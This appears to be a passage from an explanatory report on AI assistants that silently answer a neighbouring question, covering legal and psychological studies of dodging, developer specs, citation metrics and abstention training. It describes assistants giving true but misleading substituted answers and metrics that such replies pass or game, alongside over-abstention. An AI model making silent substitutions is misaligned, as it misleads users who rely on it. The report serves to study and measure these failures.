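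The sentence "I can't find the rule for shop purchases" prevents the inference because the customer then has another explanation for why the reply is about online orders. A silent substitution can contain the same fact as a disclosed alternative, but it lacks this explanation.

### A true answer under oath

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A true statement can also mislead people by leaving them with a false belief. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a witness who gave a true but misleading answer had committed perjury.

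Samuel Bronston owned a film company with bank accounts in several countries. When the company sought an arrangement with its creditors, a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months.

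Both answers were true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques of more than $180,000. The prosecution argued that Bronston had talked about the company to imply that he had never had a personal account. A jury convicted him of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

In a footnote, the Supreme Court explained how such a reply could mislead, in terms close to Grice's. A questioner may assume that a competent witness has some reason for an answer that seems irrelevant. Bronston's answer about the company's account is relevant to a question about personal accounts only if he means that there were none, so the questioner infers a denial that he never stated. In the laptop case, the customer likewise assumes a connection between online orders and the shop.

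The Court nevertheless reversed the conviction unanimously. The perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he "does not believe to be true", and Bronston had not done that. The Court accepted that people might reasonably infer a denial in casual conversation, but it declined to make the implication a crime. It said the lawyer's job was to notice that Bronston had not answered and to ask again.

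The Court also worried that honest witnesses might be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what an answer implied. People under pressure often give answers that don't quite fit the question, because they misunderstand it or read too much into it. The U.S. Department of Justice's guide *Perjury Cases* states the resulting rule that the jury considers whether the witness believed the answer, not whether the witness meant to mislead.

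These are reasons for limiting a criminal penalty. They don't show that the answer was harmless, and they apply poorly to a customer who asks a shop's AI assistant about a refund. A lawyer is trained to spot evasions and can press a witness who must answer. The customer can also ask again, but only if they notice that the reply didn't answer their question. Even then, the assistant may search the same documents and repeat the 30-day answer.

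The Court contrasted perjury with fraud. The law of fraud is stricter about false impressions built from true statements, because the speaker selects and arranges those statements. In a courtroom, the lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness gets to say. A retailer's assistant is closer to the fraud case, since it chooses which passage to repeat and how to word it. The comparison is imperfect because fraud requires intent to deceive, and an assistant may have just overlooked the word "shop". The trial judge in Bronston's case had told the jury to acquit if the witness had misunderstood the question. An assistant that misreads a question hasn't lied either, but the customer ends up with the same false belief.

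The opinion also helps settle whether a bare "30 days" is true or false. The trial judge had imagined a person who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, said "five". The Supreme Court doubted that this was even technically true, because we must judge an answer against the question it claims to answer. It also pointed out that "five" gives the questioner no hint that anything is wrong. Judged against the laptop question, a bare "30 days" is false if the shop's limit is 14 days. "You can return an online order within 30 days" is true but unresponsive, and the word "online" at least gives the customer a chance to notice the mismatch.

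### Listeners who forgot the question

Rogers and Norton ran four experiments to test whether people take such chances. They used a mock political debate in which a speaker dodged a question by answering a different one without saying so.

In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute video. The moderator asked the second speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and the speaker gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Afterwards, the viewers picked the topic of the question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror.

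When the speaker had answered the question, 85% of viewers correctly identified what the moderator had asked. When the speaker had responded to the drug question with the health care answer, only 45% did. If the other 55% had picked at random among the three wrong options, about 18% of viewers would have picked health care. But 40% did, so the answer seems to have convinced many viewers that the moderator had asked about health care.

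Part of the gap between 85% and 45% arose because viewers who had forgotten the health care question could work it out from an answer about health care, while that answer didn't help viewers who had forgotten the drug question. The 85% is therefore too high as a measure of how many viewers remembered the question. The 45% is probably too high as well, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

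Viewers' instructions strongly affected whether they remembered the question. Some viewers had no task, some had to consider whether they liked the speakers, and others had to check whether the speakers answered the questions. Among those who saw the dodge, 39% of the viewers with no task remembered the drug question, compared with 25% of those judging likeability and 69% of those watching for dodges. Rogers and Norton conclude that people normally attend to what they think of a speaker and have little attention left for checking relevance. They base this partly on the fact that 39% and 25% did not differ significantly, which is weak evidence that the viewers with no task were judging likeability. The improvement to 69% is much clearer, though almost a third of the viewers watching for dodges still got the question wrong.

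The table shows the main result of each study. The row for Study 4 covers only viewers who did not have the question on the screen.

| Study | People in the study | Remembered the question when the speaker answered it | Remembered it after the dodge | Thought it was about health care after the dodge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 85% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% | 26% |
| 3 | 275 | 84% | 67% | 24% |
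| 4 | 288 | 85% | 39% | 44% |

The effect appeared every time, but its size varied widely. Studies 3 and 4 showed online viewers the same dodge, but 67% remembered the question in one study and 39% in the other, so no single figure from these studies is a reliable estimate of how often people miss a dodge, even for this one debate.

### When a dodge costs the speaker

A dodge is easier to miss when the question asked is more like the one answered. Study 2 used audio and added a question about the War on Terror, which the speaker again answered by talking about health care. Of the listeners who heard that question, 70% remembered it, compared with 54% for the drug question. A separate group had rated drugs as closer to health care (4.90 on a seven-point scale) than the War on Terror was (2.98).

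Listeners also rated how much they liked and trusted the speaker, and how honest and capable the speaker seemed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.46 when the speaker answered the question asked and 3.28 when the speaker answered the similar one, a difference that could be due to chance. The average fell to 2.75 when the speaker responded to a question about terrorism by talking about health care.

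In the individual ratings, listeners who remembered the terrorism question gave the speaker much lower marks, with a correlation of −0.49 between remembering and rating. For the drug question the correlation was 0.08, so listeners who remembered it were no harsher than those who had forgotten it. They may not have realised that the speaker hadn't answered it, or may have thought health care was close enough. Listeners can remember a question without noticing that it hasn't been answered, and the studies measured only memory.

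*Artful Dodging in the Courtroom* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) describes a dodge that people did notice. When asked whether a former trainer had ever injected him with a syringe, the baseball player Barry Bonds rambled about friendship and growing up as a celebrity's child. A jury convicted him of obstruction of justice for the answer, though an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015. An assistant that answered the laptop question with the retailer's history would be similarly easy to catch. Answering with the 30-day rule is much harder to catch because the rule is so close to what the customer wanted.

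Study 3 compared a smooth dodge with a clumsy answer. In one version, the speaker answered the health care question in the same words as before, but with pauses and many "um"s and "uh"s. Viewers rated this speaker 2.78, lower than both the speaker who smoothly dodged the drug question (3.24) and the one who smoothly answered the health care question (3.31).

Study 4 tested whether it helps to keep the question on screen during the answer, as some television networks have done. After a dodge, 88% of viewers who had the text in front of them remembered the question, compared with 39% of those who didn't. When the speaker did answer the question, the figures were 95% and 85%. This simple change greatly improved recall after a dodge, which is unsurprising because the question stayed in view throughout the answer. Study 4 did not ask whether viewers thought the speaker had answered it.

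### What changes in a written chat

A chat shows the question on the screen, as one version of the debate did. The customer also wrote the question and wants the answer, while the viewers were paid a small amount to watch strangers discuss politics, so customers should be much less likely to forget the question. They can also reread the answer. In a preliminary test for Study 1, 48 people read the speaker's answer as text, and 94% correctly identified the question it fitted.

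Other features of a chat make a substitution easier to miss. Study 2 suggests that a dodge is harder to notice when its subject is close to that of the question. Drugs and health care are separate subjects, but the laptop question and the online policy differ mainly in where the customer bought the laptop and whether it is faulty, so this substitution should be hard to notice. A long reply can also push the question off the screen, and a voice assistant never displays it. Many chat services give each conversation a short title, but "Laptop returns" would fit the wrong policy as well as the right one. Rogers and Norton warn that television captions such as "the economy" are similarly so vague that a dodge can seem to answer them.

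The studies also leave open whether people in a direct conversation would catch more dodges than an audience. An employer who questions a late employee cares more about the answer than someone half-watching a debate, but taking part in a conversation also takes attention. Political interest didn't seem to help in Study 1, where people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election missed the dodge as often as those who hadn't. Voting is only a rough measure of interest, so this doesn't show that a customer with the price of a laptop at stake would miss a dodge as often.

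The debate viewers mostly lost track of what the moderator had asked. The laptop customer may remember exactly what they asked, see that the reply is about online orders, and still draw the inference that Grice described, concluding that the shop must have the same rule. Keeping the question visible helps with forgetting, but only a statement that the shop's rule is missing explains why the assistant brought up online orders.

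Under the earlier calculation for a disclosed alternative, the online rule could stop being worth mentioning once a third of customers mistook it for the answer to their question. Between 24% and 44% of the debate audiences thought the question asked was the one the speaker chose to answer. They were listening to a politician and had not been told that he or she was answering a different question, so the range can't be applied directly to customers, but it does show that misreading by a third of an audience is realistic.

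An experiment on the laptop question could measure this directly. Researchers could give people the online rule alone, the rule with the gap stated before it, or the rule with the gap stated after it, then ask each person by what date they would return the laptop. The answers would identify people who remembered their question but still drew the wrong conclusion, which the memory test in the debate studies could not do.

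### Why readers may prefer the substitute

People also seem to like a confident reply to the wrong question. Study 3 suggests this, as do experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, in which people preferred wrong or vague replies from an AI to open refusals.

These preferences may have different causes. Viewers in Study 3 heard the same words about health care in both the smooth and the clumsy version, so their lower ratings of the clumsy version must come from the delivery. Nahar and colleagues' participants disliked receiving no answer. Neither cause implies that people would knowingly choose an answer to another question over being told that the answer is missing.

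Study 3 also suggests that disclosure may be less unpopular when it is brief and unapologetic. A reply that opens with three apologetic sentences about the limits of the search may come across like the speaker who kept saying "um", though a written hedge differs from a spoken stumble. "I can't find the rule for shop purchases" is just as honest and sounds much more competent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

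OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats a true but misleading reply as a fault. In one example from the October 2025 edition, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles (OpenAI, 2025). A reply that gives only the distance in kilometres, about 150 million, is true, but OpenAI marks it as a violation with the explanation "Misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict".

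OpenAI approves a reply that says the assistant can't answer in miles and then gives the figure in kilometres. It also rejects a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as unhelpful. In this example, then, OpenAI prefers a disclosed alternative to both silent substitution and abstention. The argument for disclosure is even stronger for the laptop, because anyone can convert kilometres to miles, but nobody can work out a shop's returns policy from the online one. The argument against abstention is weaker for the laptop, because the 30-day figure may not contain everything the user wanted, as the figure in kilometres does.

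The example concerns a developer's instruction, not a failed search. Under the rule behind it, an assistant must not "quietly apply" an instruction in a way that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. Even then, the assistant should acknowledge the conflict in broad terms if honesty requires it. If a retailer told its assistant never to discuss shop purchases, the assistant could keep that instruction private and still tell the customer that it can't help with returns to a shop.

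OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in this edition include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. That covers a missing returns policy more directly than the example about miles does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

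In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI is writing about people's goals there, not search results, but an assistant makes a similar choice for a customer when it decides, without saying so, that the online rule is what they need. If the assistant offers the rule openly, the customer can decide whether it helps.

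Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not deceive people, including through technically true statements or misleading implicature. Claude should also acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, and tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. The laptop customer would then learn that they need to ask the shop. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Both approaches rule out silently replacing the shop's rule with the online one.

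Published rules describe what a developer wants, which can differ from what its models do. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new edition, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

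A model can also mislead someone while obeying the rules about deception. Anthropic's rule forbids Claude to try to create a false impression, and in OpenAI's example the assistant knows that the user asked for miles. A model that has overlooked the word "shop" isn't trying to mislead anyone and sees no conflict to mention. It could follow both rules and still send the customer back too late. OpenAI's value of care, which Newsroom America describes as including work that people can rely on, fits this failure better than honesty does, because the model needed to compare the policy with the question before it replied.

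## Whether citation checks detect an answer to the wrong question

If a model hasn't compared the policy with the customer's question, a check on the finished reply could still catch the mistake, but many automatic checks only compare each statement with its cited source. They can catch an invented limit such as "45 days". But if the assistant writes "You can return an online order within 30 days of delivery" and cites the page on online orders, the reply will pass because the page contains that rule, even if it doesn't answer the customer's question.

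### How evaluators test attribution

Attribution is whether the cited source supports a statement. Under the usual standard, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" if someone who has read the source would agree that "According to this source, [statement]." A false statement can meet this standard. If a page gives the wrong date, for example, a reply that repeats the date and cites the page is still attributable.

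Automatic tests usually treat this as a question of entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Customers can return any online order within 30 days" entails "Customers can return a laptop they ordered online within 30 days", but not "Customers can return any laptop within 30 days". A program splits the reply into single statements, and a language model judges whether the cited source entails each one. Two measures summarise the results:

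citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

Suppose a reply makes four factual statements and has five citations. If four of the citations support the statements they follow, precision is 80%. If three of the statements have full support, recall is 75%.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search and research tools, calculate similar measures from two grids. Each grid has a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the first, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise. In the second, Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i. Then:

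citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Fᵢⱼ

Citation accuracy is precision, the share of a reply's citations that are correct. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the reply includes. In their example, a reply has seven citations, four of them correct, and ten correct citations were possible. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

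### Why a silent substitution passes

The reply about online orders has one statement and one source. It cites the source, and the source supports the statement, so the reply scores 100% on all four measures. None of the formulas includes the customer's question, so the reply would get the same scores if the customer had asked about gift cards. The question is also missing from the prompt for the judge that fills in the second grid for Venkit and colleagues, which contains only the document and the statement.

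The result is less predictable for a bare "30 days", because the program has to turn it into a full statement before checking it. If the program fills in the missing words from the question, the statement becomes "You have 30 days to return a faulty laptop bought in the shop", which the page on online orders doesn't support. If it fills them in from the source, the statement is about online orders and passes. A developer can therefore catch some very short answers to the wrong question by completing each reply with words from the user's question. This doesn't help when the reply is already a full sentence about online orders.

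### Two assistants with perfect citations

Suppose a developer tests two assistants, A and B, on 100 questions. The search finds a passage that answers the question in 60 cases and only a related passage in the other 40. A answers all 100 with perfect citations, but 40 of its replies answer a different question from the one asked. B answers 54 of the first 60 correctly and declines the other 6. Of the other 40, it declines 38 and answers a different question in 2.

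| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 56% |
| Citation precision and recall | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that address the question asked | 60 of 100 (60%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Substitutions when only an adjacent passage was available | 40 of 40 (100%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Over-abstention | 0 of 60 (0%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

System A gives six more correct answers than System B, and a developer who looked only at coverage and citations would choose it. But under the earlier scoring rule, with a penalty of c for each substitution, A scores 60 − 40c and B scores 54 − 2c, so B is better when c exceeds 6/38, or about 0.16.

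The result depends heavily on how many questions lack an answer. Suppose A and B kept the same behavior on Do Rosario and colleagues' 1,000 questions, only 18 of which lacked an answer in the documents. Then 98.2% of A's answers would address the question asked, compared with 99.9% of B's. B would also score below A until the penalty passed about 5.7, because B would refuse many questions unnecessarily. An assistant can therefore get an excellent overall responsiveness score even if it answers a different question every time it lacks an answer, so developers should report results for unanswerable questions separately.

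### Measures that take the question into account

A judge needs to see the question as well as the reply to detect an answer to the wrong question. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), pairs each of 1,719 requests with a document and an instruction to use nothing else. The judges, which are language models, first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately address the request. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the response. A disqualified response counts as inaccurate even if the document supports all its claims.

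The team added this eligibility check because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response mentions only unspecified "challenges". All the published examples of ineligible responses are vague, and none answers a different question. But a response that explained second-quarter revenue instead should also fail if the judge noticed the wrong quarter.

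An honest abstention would fail too. This is reasonable in FACTS Grounding, because the people who wrote the requests made sure they could be answered from the documents. If a developer used the same check on the laptop question, "I can't find the rule for shop purchases" would score zero, and so would an answer that gave the online rule. To score them differently, the developer would first have to label each question as answerable or unanswerable from the passages.

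The judges in FACTS Grounding also make many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues tested how well they check grounding on 402 responses that people had labelled. With the best prompt for each, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained an unsupported claim. Those figures don't cover the separate eligibility check. The judges are also old, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark with the same requests and newer judges.

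#### Working backwards from the reply

An answer-relevance score estimates which question a reply answers. A language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it could be answering. A program then averages their similarity to the user's question q. In the version associated with RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented assistants, the formula is:

relevance = [sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)] ÷ n

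For the laptop reply, the model might write "How long do I have to return an online order?" Anyone who compared this with the customer's question could see the substitution, but the similarity score might not reflect it, because the two questions are on the same topic and both ask for a time limit. That kind of similarity is why the search returned the online policy.

This method handles abstentions badly because they contain little that the model can turn into a question. Some versions give any noncommittal reply a score of zero, so an assistant could raise its average by answering a nearby question instead of abstaining.

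#### Checking for required facts

Evaluators can also list the facts that a good answer must contain and measure how many of them the reply includes. If the shop's limit is 14 days, the list for the laptop question would include that figure, and a reply that gave only the rule for online orders would score zero. The judge's task is fairly simple because it checks one fact at a time, but the method's reliability depends at least as much on the list. If the list draws on passages that are merely "Related" to the question, as in the TREC 2025 evaluation, it could include the 30-day limit for online orders, and a reply that substituted that limit would earn credit.

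If the documents don't contain the answer, the list should include a statement that the answer is missing, because an honest abstention can't earn any points without that item. A plain abstention and a disclosed alternative would then both pass, while a silent substitution would fail. The main drawback is the work of finding out what the documents contain before writing each list.

#### DeepTRACE's share of relevant statements

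Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through nine public AI search and research tools in August 2025. One of their eight measures was the share of statements in a reply that were relevant to the question. Among the research tools, this share ranged from 12.4% for Gemini to 87.5% for GPT-5.

Despite its name, this measure would probably miss a substitution. Its prompt includes the question, but the judge must count a sentence as relevant if it contains anything related to the answer. The prompt describes cited sentences as almost always relevant and limits irrelevant ones to filler such as introductions and conclusions. A cited sentence about online orders would therefore count as relevant to the laptop question. "I can't find the rule" might count as filler, because it contains no information about returns.

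The low scores also raise doubts about the judge. Under such lenient instructions, Gemini's score of 12.4% would mean that about 88% of its sentences were filler, which is hard to believe of a research report. Venkit and colleagues compared the judge's decisions about factual support with human labels on 100 statements and found a moderate correlation of 0.62, but they report no such comparison for relevance.

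Their measures came from an earlier study in which users described problems with these tools. One of the 16 resulting recommendations was to give no answer when the information can't be found, but the team didn't develop a measure for it. They also say they didn't evaluate whether the answers were right.

### Answers that belong to another state

Counting substitutions is hard even when the correct answers are known. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested whether models answer a question about one US state with another state's rule. The questions covered three income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These limits vary by state, and Feng asked about each one for all 50 states and the District of Columbia, making 153 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each question twice from memory, without documents or citations.

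Counting wrong answers that match another state's current limit gives only a rough count of substitutions. The 51 jurisdictions share just 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so many matches are coincidences. For parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41% of the federal poverty level. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure. In contrast, its answer of 218% for one of Indiana's limits matched Kentucky's limit, and Indiana had not used that value from 2018 to 2025.

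Feng therefore checked each wrong answer against the state's own figures before comparing it with other states'. Those figures included earlier limits and alternative versions of the same limit, since states can report some limits with or without an extra five percentage points. The table shows how many substitutions remained as the checks became stricter. It includes only answers the model gave both times.

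| What counted as a substitution | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer that matched another state's limit | 37 | 47 |
| The same, after checking the other convention and some earlier years | 16 | 32 |
| The same, after checking every year from 2018 (main result) | 10 | 25 |
| The same, after also excluding any other number in the state's records | 8 | 15 |

In the main result, substitutions made up 6.5% of Claude's 153 items and 16.3% of GPT's. This difference is less certain than it looks because requiring two identical answers removed more of Claude's answers than GPT's. Claude repeated its answer on 77% of the questions and GPT on 93%. When one matching answer was enough, the counts were 27 for Claude and 34 for GPT, a difference that could be due to chance.

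The same problem affects any measure that identifies a substitution by matching an answer to a neighbouring question, including the adoption rate in *Lazy Grounding*. An answer of "30 days" might come from the online policy or from the shop's own limit last year. Fixing the first error requires a better comparison of conditions, while fixing the second requires newer documents. The cause is easier to trace in a retrieval-augmented assistant than it was for Feng, because the developer can see which passage the assistant cited.

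### What two large audits measured

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest human audits of AI answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of responses, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The responses date from May and June 2025, and companies have since updated the models.

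A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), divides sourcing failures into 14 categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; key claims without a source |
| Unsuitable sources | Off the topic; too many or too few; out of date; the wrong kind, such as satire; weak editorial control; partisan |
| Unsupported claims | The source doesn't contain or support the claim |
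| Sources that are hard to check | Behind a paywall, in another language or only a general page; links that never existed |
| Misleading attribution | A false claim that an outlet has no coverage; a claim credited to an outlet without a link to it; agency reports credited to the wrong outlet |

The laptop reply would not fall into any of these categories. It cites a current page from the retailer, the page supports the claim, and the customer can open it. Even the category for off-topic sources doesn't apply, because an adjacent passage is on topic by definition.

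The guide has a category for off-topic responses but places it under missing context. When asked how President Trump had calculated tariffs, Copilot gave no information about the calculation but mentioned that Brexit had let the United Kingdom avoid tariffs on the European Union. In a subtler case, Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and replied that no astronauts were currently stranded. The reviewers marked this reply as not answering the question.

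The journalists' rating form had no specific item for whether a response answered the question. The journalists rated accuracy, quotations, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. They could penalise an off-topic response under context, but that score also includes answers that were merely too brief. The audit therefore does not measure how often assistants answered a different question. It also excluded refusals from its scores, so declining did not affect an assistant's rating. Assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

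#### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, reach far more people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into separate claims and used a language model to compare 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages.

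| Label | Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% after rounding, but the true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The team couldn't read cited social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims, and weather pages often changed before the team collected them. If the social media pages supported every claim they might have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

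The judge was much more reliable than the one in *DeepTRACE*, agreeing with people on 98 of 100 claims. Both errors overstated the support. But a silent substitution would still get the label "Clear", because the labels describe only how well the pages support a claim. Even evidence about the wrong year can pass. In one of the team's examples, an overview gave an expected finishing time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only a typical length. The claim received the label "Vague", which counts as support.

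It would also be hard to measure responsiveness for all of these overviews, because most of the searches were a few words, such as the name of a county, and didn't ask a definite question. But 2,716 of the overviews responded to searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "when". A judge could usefully extend the study by comparing those overviews with the questions.

Citation checks can also reject correct answers. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews with 4,326 searches from the SimpleQA benchmark and found that the newer version was accurate 91% of the time. But the cited pages didn't support 56% of the accurate answers. A citation check would reject those answers, yet it would pass an unhelpful answer to a different question if the cited page supported it.

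Oumi also reports that about half of the overviews contained unsupported facts, compared with 11.0% of claims in the larger study. Most of the gap comes from counting overviews instead of claims, since one unsupported claim is enough for an overview to count. Xu and colleagues found full support for every claim in 41.9% of overviews, so the other 58.1% had at least one claim without full support.

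### The smallest useful set of measures

A developer can detect substitution with three measures: citation precision, substitution rate and over-abstention. The test needs to include both questions that the passages answer and questions for which the passages are only adjacent. The substitution rate is the share of the second group for which the assistant answers a different question without saying so. The table applies the three measures to the two earlier systems and to two extreme cases.

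| Assistant | Citation precision | Substitution rate | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| System B | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| Answers every question, inventing a figure when the passages lack one | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Declines every question | No citations | 0% | 100% |

A seriously faulty assistant could get a perfect score on any two of these three measures. System A would look perfect without the substitution rate, as would the assistant that invents figures without citation precision, and an assistant that declines everything without over-abstention. A single combined score would again depend on how many unanswerable questions the test contained.

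Measuring the substitution rate requires a judge that sees both the question and the reply. The judge should write down the question that the reply answers and compare it with the user's, one condition at a time. If the two questions differ and the AI doesn't say that it left the user's question unanswered, the reply counts as a substitution.

People should label a sample of the same replies to test the judge. The sample should include many pairs of questions that differ in only one condition, because a judge that detects a restaurant guide in a reply about elections may still miss the word "online" in a reply about a shop.

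## Whether training can teach a model to decline only when it should

A judge that can spot a substitution could also help train a model not to make one. Developers usually change a finished model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the replies they want. It is easy to teach a model to say "I don't know", but much harder to teach it to say so exactly when the passages lack the answer.

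### Adding "I don't know" to the training answers

Joren and colleagues tried the simplest method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took 2,000 questions with retrieved passages and made three versions of the training set. The first kept all the correct answers. The second replaced 400 of them, chosen at random, with "I don't know". The third also replaced 400 answers with "I don't know", but only for questions whose passages were insufficient to answer them. The table shows the results on HotpotQA.

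| Model | Fine-tuning | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| | Correct answers only | 39.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% |
| | 400 random "I don't know" | 39.2% | 28.6% | 32.2% |
| | 400 "I don't know" for insufficient passages | 38.0% | 30.4% | 31.6% |
| Mistral | None | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| | Correct answers only | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| | 400 random "I don't know" | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
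| | 400 "I don't know" for insufficient passages | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

After fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples, both models abstained less than they had before any fine-tuning, though the team had expected them to abstain more. Training on answers alone lowered abstention, and including the "I don't know" examples raised it only slightly, which wasn't enough to make up for the drop.

The labels probably explain why. When the 400 "I don't know" examples are chosen at random, that answer appears with good passages as often as with bad ones, so the model can't learn from the passages when to use it. Choosing examples with insufficient passages should work better, but only 44% of the HotpotQA questions in the set the team drew on had sufficient context. About 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples therefore had insufficient context. Of those, 400 had "I don't know" as their target and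 the other 720 or so had an ordinary answer, so even this version trained the model to answer from insufficient passages almost twice as often as to decline.

Results varied widely between versions of the model saved at different points in training, and the team kept the version with the most correct answers, which also favoured answering. The experiment is good evidence against adding a few refusals to an ordinary training set, but we can't conclude much from it about training sets with consistent labels.

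### The same question with and without its evidence

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, made the labels consistent. They gave the model each training question three times with different passages:

| Passages | Target reply |
|---|---|
| Supporting documents | The correct answer |
| Supporting documents and distracting ones | The correct answer |
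| Distracting documents only | "Insufficient information." |

The distracting documents are related to the question, and some conflict with the right answer. Including them in the middle row keeps the model from treating disagreement as a reason to refuse. Training then minimises a total loss:

loss = L(answer, supporting) + L(answer, both) + 0.5 × L(abstention, distracting)

Each L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target reply, so L is near 0 when that reply is almost certain and large when it is unlikely.

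The team trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 of these triplets and tested it on 863 other questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions. Each test question appeared both with and without its supporting documents.

| Training | Correct with support | Answered without support |
|---|---|---|
| None, but an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
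| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| All three rows, with distracting documents from other questions | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Full method | 66.1% | 0% |

The full method removed every unsupported answer with almost no loss of accuracy, and it did the same for a Llama and a Mistral model. It worked nearly as well when a different kind of search chose the distracting documents. A model that had learned to decline when the passages were plainly irrelevant, having been taken from other questions, still answered two-thirds of the time when they were on topic but did not contain the answer. Developers who build refusal examples from random passages will therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

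But the method failed when the passages contained only part of the evidence. When they included only one of the documents needed to answer a multi-step question, the trained model still answered 83.1% of the time. It answered between 76.5% and 99.3% of the time in three other tests, where the evidence was insufficient in different ways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether partly relevant evidence is enough remains an open problem.

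The laptop question is another of these failures, because the online policy is only partly relevant to it. The model seems to have learned to check whether any supporting document is present, instead of whether the documents contain every necessary fact. None of the training triplets contained partial evidence, so adding some that do is an obvious next experiment.

### Rewarding answers, abstentions and errors separately

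To fine-tune a model on fixed replies, a developer must decide in advance which questions the model should decline. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The developer chooses how replies are scored, which determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns a. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer when p is above (1 + a)/2.

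| Reward for abstaining, a | Threshold for answering | Better choice if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | Answer |
| 0 | 50% | Answer |
| 0.5 | 75% | Abstain |

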